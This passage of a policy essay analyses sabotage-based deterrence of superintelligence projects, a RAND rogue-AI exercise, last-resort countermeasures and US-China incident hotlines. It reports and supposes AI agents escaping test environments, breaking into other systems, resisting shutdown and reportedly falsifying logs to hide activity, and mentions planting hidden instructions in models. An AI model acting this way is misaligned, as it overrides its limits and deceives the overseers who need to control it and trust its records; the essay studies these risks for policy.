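Chinese leaders do not currently seem to believe this. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to copy the technology after the Americans build it. In that case, China would want to spy on American laboratories but would have little reason to sabotage them.

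### What would a rival see, and when would it act?

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its computers are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less hardware. This is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. American analysts could also overestimate China's progress. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, they might mistake this for a superintelligence project and recommend sabotage.

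Better spying would help, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, and the rival cannot easily tell which the spy came to do.

A state also has to decide how much progress should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which a rival could react. AI already helps human researchers, and its share of the work can grow gradually, with no obvious moment to attack. A model trained for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research.

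Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states could use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors. But to make the threat believable, a state has to know when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspectors to find out.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for others to notice and respond.

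The comparison with infrastructure supports the proposal less than its proponents suggest. A power grid failure is obvious, and no company causes one as part of its normal business. AI companies train new models all the time, so a vague threat could leave them unsure which training run would provoke an attack on their data centre.

### How much would sabotage delay a project?

In RAND's first response to the proposal, in March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr repeats the argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That seems right for an attempt to destroy a whole industry, but a saboteur who only wanted to stop one training run would have far fewer targets, since the largest runs still depend on a small number of very big sites.

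Even then, the project might recover quickly. Developers monitor a model's performance during training and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. Replacing destroyed chips takes longer, but the owner can rent or build more elsewhere. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and has not yet seen sabotage stop development in one. The players' choices are weak evidence of what real attacks would do, but they show how both sides might get used to sabotage and carry on.

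Delaney mentions that sabotage might have longer-lasting effects if China planted hidden instructions in an American model, or just claimed to have done so. The US military might then be afraid to use the model for anything important, and engineers would have trouble proving that it contained no hidden instructions.

The physical targets may also become harder to reach if companies spread training across many sites or move it into protected buildings. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only ballistic missiles would be left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model in a particular data centre might then fire on it and risk a nuclear war.

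Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects too much. According to Delaney, this could mean that a government that preferred MAIM to a race should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. This is the most awkward part of the proposal, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a laboratory that foreign spies can enter is also easier for criminals to enter. Inspections could give rivals the information without weakening security, but they would need an agreement that the United States and China do not have.

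### Would the threat stop anyone?

The RAND analysis argues that even if China could reliably destroy an American project, the threat might not persuade the United States to give it up, because stopping voluntarily would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. It might as well continue and hope that the attack failed. Abecassis adds that a delay is a weak punishment for someone who expects to win permanent security.

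Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway. They say the threat would still be useful if it steered a rival away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, or made it spend money on protection. They add that a rival that ignored every warning and hardened its project would reveal its intentions. However, because of the security dilemma, a state that hardened its data centres only because it feared sabotage would look the same.

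Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is less of a problem for the threat of sabotage than some critics thought. Wildeford and Delaney listed it among the reasons that MAD works and MAIM fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by breaking projects, whether or not the victim knows who did it. But a victim that wants revenge might still retaliate against the wrong country. Mueller thinks better attribution would help in every version of the strategy. He also notes that a state is hard to deter if it expects its attack to stay secret, though small, secret attacks tend to do less damage.

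Some attacks would be too dangerous to threaten convincingly. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack. Chinese leaders might prefer a possible future under American domination to a war that could soon destroy their cities.

### A small model of the decision

A simple formula helps to show how these disagreements fit together. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A state attacks if:

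s × p × L > C + r × W

Here s is the chance that the sabotage works, p is the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead, and L is the loss they would suffer if it did. C is the cost of the attack, r is the chance that it starts a war, and W is the loss from that war.

Let s = 0.5, L = 100, C = 2, r = 0.05 and W = 200. The left side is then 50 × p and the right side is 2 + 10 = 12. An attack is worthwhile if p is above 12 ÷ 50, or 0.24.

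If the true chance of a decisive lead is 10 percent, the expected benefit of attacking is 5 and the expected harm is 12, so the state should wait. But if its analysts misread a new data centre and report a 30 percent chance, the expected benefit appears to be 15 and the state attacks. This error leaves the state 7 units worse off on average and exposes it to a one-in-twenty risk of war.

| What changes | Attack pays if p is above |
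|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| Leaders come to see the loss as twice as bad (L = 200) | 0.12 |
| Successful sabotage removes only half the danger | 0.48 |
| The chance of war rises to 20 percent (r = 0.2) | 0.84 |
| The chance of war rises to 25 percent (r = 0.25) | Never |
| A weaker but quieter cyberattack (s = 0.2, r = 0.01) | 0.20 |

In the last row, the cyberattack is much less likely to work than the original attack, but leaders would be willing to try it on weaker evidence because it is less likely to start a war. Mueller similarly argues that making an attack unlikely to succeed does little to discourage it if the attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying.

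Alarming language can change the decision too. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by the team that made the proposal, described a threat to national security as existential and said that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 promised American "global AI dominance". An official may choose such words to persuade voters or Congress, but analysts in Beijing also read them. If the words raise the analysts' estimate of p from 0.15 to 0.30, the decision in the model changes from waiting to attacking, although nothing has changed in any laboratory.

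For this reason, Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what its AI will do. He admits that the US government has little influence over how AI is portrayed compared with AI companies, which attract investment by promising a revolution.

The model compares attacking only with doing nothing, when a state could also negotiate, steal its rival's AI or try to catch up. It treats the decision as a single event, though the victim may rebuild in secret, move faster than before and sabotage the attacker in return. It also treats the chance of war as fixed, when that chance depends on timing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and sabotage during such a crisis would be far more dangerous than at a calmer time. The model gives no weight to people in other countries, who would suffer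 from a nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI without having any say in the decision.

It also leaves out the rival's ability to retaliate after a successful attack, which is the main reason MAD has held. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a formula for a nuclear first strike. If π is the chance of disarming the enemy completely, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of attacking, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π. With I = 2 and D = 200, the threshold is 204 if the strike has an even chance of success and 1,820 if the chance is one in ten. Secure nuclear forces make π so small that no prize is big enough. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race would have no comparable way to retaliate, which gives both sides a strong reason to hurry. Fearon would dispute this assumption, since a state that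 had lost the AI race would still have its nuclear-armed submarines.

### The record of Osirak and Stuxnet

States have sabotaged each other's nuclear programmes for decades, with mixed results. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq never rebuilt it. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons capability without a firm programme, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was easier to hide. Foreign governments learned how far the scientists had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

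Supporters of the raid can fairly point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when military defeat and UN inspectors ended the programme. Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have progressed with a working reactor. The raid removed one route to a bomb but seems to have made Iraq more determined to find another.

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. Abecassis says it probably affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. It did not respond with military force, but it built up its own hacking units. American prosecutors later charged Iranians with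 attacks on US banks between 2011 and 2013. Iran had other reasons to want such units, so Stuxnet may not have been the cause.

Neither attack led directly to a war, which is encouraging for MAIM. But that may be mainly because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons or could easily strike back at the time. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and could easily strike back.

Sabotage may also delay an AI project for less time than a nuclear one, because an engineer can copy a model's weights to another site in hours, while a reactor takes years to replace. But if AI progress was fast enough, losing three months could decide the race, though it would hardly matter to a nuclear programme that takes a decade. Governments would then be most tempted to sabotage a rival's project when both sides were most frightened.

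### The Gulf data centres

In March 2026, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes came while Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes. Cloud services in the region failed, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

The attacks show that data centres are physically vulnerable, even in countries with expensive air defences, and that being civilian property does not protect them in a war. *AI Sovereignty* compares data centres with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

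The strikes are poor evidence for MAIM itself. The buildings provided ordinary cloud services, and nothing public suggests that the attacker was trying to stop a frontier model. A war was already under way, so the strikes do not show how a state would react to a sudden attack in peacetime. Mueller had warned in 2025 that AI facilities could become targets in wars about something else. Amazon's advice to its customers also supports the critics' point about dispersed computing, at least for computing work that can be moved.

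The data centres hit in the strikes stood on Emirati and Bahraini soil but belonged to an American company, and their customers came from many countries. If a state sabotaged a frontier project in such a place, several governments might consider it an attack on them, a problem the proposal does not resolve.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. A public warning that a state will bomb any data centre that starts a recursion could therefore break the Charter before any attack takes place.

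Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack that is clearly about to happen, which is called pre-emption. Mueller notes that prevention, which means attacking now because the enemy may become dangerous later, is usually illegal. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid.

Training an AI model is not an armed attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that trying to dominate the world with superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger. Legal rules do change, and some governments, including the American and British ones, already interpret an "imminent" attack loosely enough to consider whether the state would get another chance to defend itself. But if a lead in research were enough to justify self-defence,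 any country that fell behind could claim a right to attack the country in front. A legal rule would need something more specific, such as proof that the leading country was preparing to use its AI against others.

Quieter sabotage falls into a less settled area:

- International law has no general ban on espionage, although nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law.
- A cyberattack that physically destroys equipment can count as force. The experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, agreed that Stuxnet did, but disagreed on whether it was serious enough to give Iran a right of self-defence.
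- Corrupting a training run without breaking any hardware would probably not be force. France would still regard it as a violation of sovereignty if it had effects on French territory. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations.
- Any of these operations could be unlawful intervention if it coerced another state over something that state has a right to decide for itself, and industrial policy is normally one such matter.

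A state may sometimes respond to an illegal act with a countermeasure that would otherwise be illegal, as long as it does not use force. A state could not justify sabotaging an AI project this way, because no treaty limits the training of AI models and the training would therefore not be an illegal act.

American law is more permissive. If the CIA sabotaged a Chinese project and the government meant to hide its role, the rules on covert action would apply. In extraordinary circumstances, they allow the president to inform only eight senior members of Congress. The president's written finding may not authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a US statute, but there is no such limit for international law. A long-standing executive order also bans assassination, which is on Delaney's list.

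The military generally needs no covert-action finding for secret cyber operations, because Congress has treated them as a traditional military activity since 2018. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of the more sensitive ones within 48 hours. The president would have to report an open missile strike to Congress within 48 hours, and would normally need its approval to keep fighting beyond 60 days.

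In most of these cases, Congress would hear about the sabotage too late to stop it, and judges usually refuse to review such decisions. The few members who knew in advance could object in private but not tell the public. That is very little review for an act that could start a war, especially one based on an intelligence estimate of what a rival's AI might do.

### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

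The RAND researchers would rather make sabotage pointless than threaten it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up with its research, and spread out and protect its own data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whoever builds it first, and to prepare defences against an enemy's AI-assisted weapons.

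These plans suit a world in which AI improves gradually and nobody suddenly gains a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects this, partly because testing discoveries and building factories take time. If he is wrong and a rival starts a reckless project that could escape its control, good defences would make that project harder to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja fear this kind of secretive, heavily protected race.

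Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Other countries can monitor both more easily than they can monitor an algorithm, and there would be time to argue about a violation before it became an emergency. The drawback is that everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. If states wrote such limits into a treaty, they could also agree in advance on inspections and on how to respond to violations. Enforcement would then have a firmer legal basis than one rival's fear of another.

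## Exercises and plans for an AI that no one controls

Threatening sabotage can influence a rival government, but it is little use once a rogue AI is already running. A rogue AI is a system that acts outside anyone's control and resists or evades shutdown. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 stopped when their operators finally noticed and switched them off. Researchers at the think tank RAND have studied what the US government might do about an AI that it could not switch off, and found very few good options.

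### An attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts.

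Each group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet secretaries and agency heads agree on advice for the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Players spoke for the office they had drawn but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attack came through self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and American intelligence agencies do not know who is responsible.

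In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computers around the world and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

Every group of players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure before the attacker reached it. But they did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down, since private companies own most of them and many robots come from abroad. Having nothing better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They moved towards more aggressive measures because they feared further attacks.

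In the second turn every group also wanted to attack the rogue AI, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would need to organise a response. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

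### Why attribution mattered most

The players' advice depended above all on who they thought had done it.

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured | China's place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
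| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

The United States could not follow all of this advice at once. If it sent forces towards Taiwan, Chinese officials would be unlikely to tell American engineers which Chinese networks the agents had infected, because they would probably assume the engineers were spies. But if China had launched the attack, American officials who shared what they knew about it would show China which defences had worked.

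Smith and colleagues report that players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would allow time for an investigation. But a rival might see a sudden effort to protect military communications as preparation for war, so somebody would have to explain it.

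### What a role-played meeting can show

Exercises like this are a good way to find missing plans. Several players had held senior government posts but could not say how the country would shut down a particular class of machine. All four groups wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any crisis. This would have been hard to learn from a questionnaire.

The exercise provides no evidence that such an attack is likely, because the researchers wrote it into the script. They say they emphasised loss of control because the possible harm is so large. They also gave the players the answer to the hardest question at the start of the second turn, whereas real officials might still be arguing about it months later. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not test whether Chinese officials would answer a call or believe what they heard.

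The agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the researchers adjusted the scenario and the options between runs. A player's wish for faster attribution doesn't show that it would lead to a better decision. RAND's researchers suggest testing this by giving future players faster attribution and seeing how they use it.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, examined three of the more extreme ideas. He chose ones that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumed an AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and that threatened an imminent catastrophe. Someone facing such an AI would accept damage that would otherwise be unthinkable.

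One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that sends a surge of voltage through wires and can burn out the equipment attached to them. Long cables pick up more of the energy, so power grids are especially vulnerable. The effect on data centres is much less certain. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and many large computing sites may have similar protection.

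The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area, which Vermeer puts at about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

People would lose electricity, communications and the computers they needed to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, it might be stronger than its opponents after the attack. Unless other governments had agreed beforehand, the launch would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" and could bring nuclear retaliation. Vermeer doubts that anyone could meet all the conditions for using this option.

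A global internet shutdown would stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and from coordinating its copies. In principle, governments could make the largest network companies stop telling each other where to send traffic, disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables.

The internet's directory of names is the easiest target for the United States, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are headquartered there. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience. Cutting physical connections would be more thorough but far harder, because there are more than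 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet. In the meantime, payments, traffic control, emergency services and some industrial systems could fail. Vermeer does not estimate how other states would react. A country that suddenly lost its internet connections during a crisis could reasonably suspect that an attack was about to begin, particularly if American agencies had cut its cables or taken over its network companies.

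The last option is to send specialised AI against the rogue system, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue system. Both are speculative and would have to break into other people's machines.

A hunter/killer AI would have one big advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to steal computing power. But it might need so much independence to win that its owners lost control of it too. A built-in off switch for the vermin would help people clean up afterwards, though the rogue AI might find and use it. Either side could slow down or damage bystanders' computers. A foreign government would see an American program breaking into its hospitals and ministries, and unless it had given permission,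 it would be right to call that a cyberattack.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but concludes that none is reliable. This is partly because he assumes the United States must act alone and quickly. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could cut the power to its own infected data centres, and none would need to attack another's.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes preparing some of these local measures now. For accidents, such as trading programs that react to each other too fast for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt a falling stock market. An AI that resists needs a different response because it will adapt. Officials would authorise each step, starting with closer monitoring and moving to more severe measures if earlier ones failed, up to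 shutting down power and factories. They would also have to eliminate the AI before lifting the restrictions, or it could start spreading again.

His plan has the same problem across borders. If an AI has copied itself to several countries, he writes, those countries must either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty.

### How an accident could become a conflict

A much smaller failure than RAND's could bring two countries close to war. In the exercise Americans were the victims, but most of the agents known to have escaped their limits in 2026 came from American companies, so it is worth imagining the reverse:

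1. An American company is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the control system of a port in Shanghai. Cranes fail, and two workers die.
2. Chinese investigators trace the connection to an American cloud provider. They know where the traffic came from but not who ordered the break-in, or whether anyone did.
3. Beijing asks Washington for an explanation. American officials have heard nothing, because the company has not noticed that its agent is missing. They deny any attack and say that no American system was involved.
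4. Chinese leaders can wait, and perhaps suffer a second attack, or disable the cloud servers now. They disable the servers.
5. The same servers run appointment systems for American hospitals. Officials in Washington, who still don't know about the agent, see an unprovoked attack on patients. Automated defences strike back, and both countries put forces on alert.

Every government in this story acts defensively on the information it has. The delay in the third step is realistic, since AI companies were slow to detect or confirm several of the real break-ins of 2026. The American denial is partly false, though nobody lied, and Beijing will have reason to doubt Washington's next assurance.

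Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the intermediate steps at which leaders normally have a chance to stop. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describe how today's systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information and speed up a spiral of escalation.

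To determine whether the United States was responsible under international law, Beijing would need to know who was running the agent. A state is responsible for what its own organs do. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this rule to AI, so if a US military cyber command had deployed the agent, the United States would be responsible whatever the agent decided by itself. If a private company had deployed it, Beijing would normally have to show that the US government had instructed, directed or controlled the operation. If several agents had triggered each other's actions, the company's share of the blame might also be unclear. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that responsibility in such cases spreads across the agents' owners, users and designers.

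### A hotline

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the proposal officials had prepared for them. Under it, each side could warn the other about a rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and any act by an autonomous system that might look like an attack.

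In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something to be established, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. If both armed forces followed such a rule, it would help most at the last step of the Shanghai story, when automated defences strike back.

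A hotline would help earlier, at the third step, but only if the American official who answered knew about the incident. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. American reporting is still largely voluntary. The threshold is also hard to set. Triolo expects a notification when an agent gets unauthorised access to systems in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Under Chan's version, Washington might not notify Beijing about an agent that had entered the port's computers but not yet damaged anything.

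Each side also has reasons to distrust the hotline. An attacker could use it to stall, and an honest caller might have to admit that a leading company had lost control of its product. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two countries to talk regularly before a crisis. Regular calls about small incidents would give officials some way to judge whether the person at the other end was usually right.

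### Shared evidence

A sincere denial is worth little by itself, because a guilty government would also deny the attack. Suppose Chinese leaders start out thinking there is an even chance that the attack was deliberate. If g is the chance that a guilty government would send a particular message and i is the chance that an innocent one would, the probability of a deliberate attack after they receive it is g ÷ (g + i). The numbers here are invented for illustration:

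| What Beijing receives | g | i | Chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial by telephone | 0.95 | 1.00 | 49% |
| The agent's logs and proof that it has stopped | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| A warning before Beijing has noticed any damage | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9% |

The early warning is the most convincing because an attacker would rarely want to send one. Washington could send it only if the company had been watching its agents closely, so company monitoring affects the risk of war as well as of a break-in.

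Logs can reveal a model's abilities, its developer's methods and weaknesses in its security, so the company and the US government would both be reluctant to hand them over. Beijing might also suspect that the logs were forged. That would be reasonable even if every American involved was honest, because VOA cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity at Hugging Face by falsifying logs. Records from the cloud provider and the port would be a useful check on the logs.

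The victim also has secrets to protect, since Chinese investigators might know about the agent only because they had been spying on the cloud provider. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that a standard for attribution must exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. It also suggests protecting sources through sealed submissions, as international criminal tribunals do. These two ideas are hard to combine unless the accused can see the sealed material or both sides trust a third party to examine it. The United States and China have no such third party for AI incidents.

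### Notice before countermeasures

The two governments could also agree that a victim will give notice before it disables anything in the other's territory. In the Shanghai story, Beijing might name the servers and wait two hours before disabling them. The cloud provider could use that time to find the agent and stop it, or at least move the hospitals' systems to other machines, and Washington would know why if Beijing disabled the servers anyway.

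The rules on state responsibility call for notice before countermeasures, except in urgent cases. Britain has said that it does not always owe notice when it responds to a covert cyber operation, because a guilty state could use the time to protect its systems and would learn what the victim had discovered. A rogue AI agent that was reading officials' messages could also see the notice and move to other computers.

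Two hours could also be too long if people were dying. An agreement would need an exception for continuing danger to life, but a frightened government would be tempted to use it every time. The rule might still help if it required the victim to limit urgent action to the machines involved and explain that action immediately afterwards.

### Does planning make people more afraid?

In 1960 Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, published a book on how the United States might survive a nuclear war. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* recalls a reviewer who called it "a moral tract on mass murder". The essay compares Kahn with the people who build AI today, but the reviewer's criticism applies at least as well to people who plan for rogue AI, because planners who spend enough time estimating losses may come to find them acceptable. At its most severe, Gruetzemacher's framework allows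 catastrophic damage from shutting down power and production if the alternative is human extinction.

Plans can also create demand for new powers. RAND's players wanted ways to shut down robots and vehicles remotely, and in two of the exercises they raised concerns about security and civil rights. A government that could stop every self-driving car during an AI attack could also stop the cars of people travelling to a protest. Published plans can also alarm rivals. Chinese officials already suspect that American chips have hidden off switches, and an American study of nuclear explosions over other countries' data centres could add to their distrust.

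The best reply is that people without a plan may do something worse. When the players in RAND's exercise had to improvise, they came up with the idea of using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer worked through the idea and found that it would probably fail and might start a nuclear war. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he says that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. Planning made an extreme measure look less attractive in this case, and it is better for a future president's advisers to learn about its risks from a paper than during a crisis.

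Much of the useful preparation, such as backup power, food and medical supplies, would also help in a storm or a conventional cyberattack. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders would be readier to order a shutdown if they knew the country could cope with it. That helps if the AI is real and dangerous, but it also makes a mistaken shutdown more likely, so leaders would still need good evidence. Some planning is already part of normal regulation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a risk that companies must assess and reduce.

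The argument for planning is weaker when each country plans in secret. If the United States secretly prepared to disable foreign networks, China would have good reason to do the same, and each would be more likely to mistake an accident for an attack by the other. The two governments could instead rehearse something like the Shanghai story together, with Chinese officials playing China. Without sharing any technology, they could learn who picks up the phone, how long a company takes to answer, and what evidence the other side would believe.
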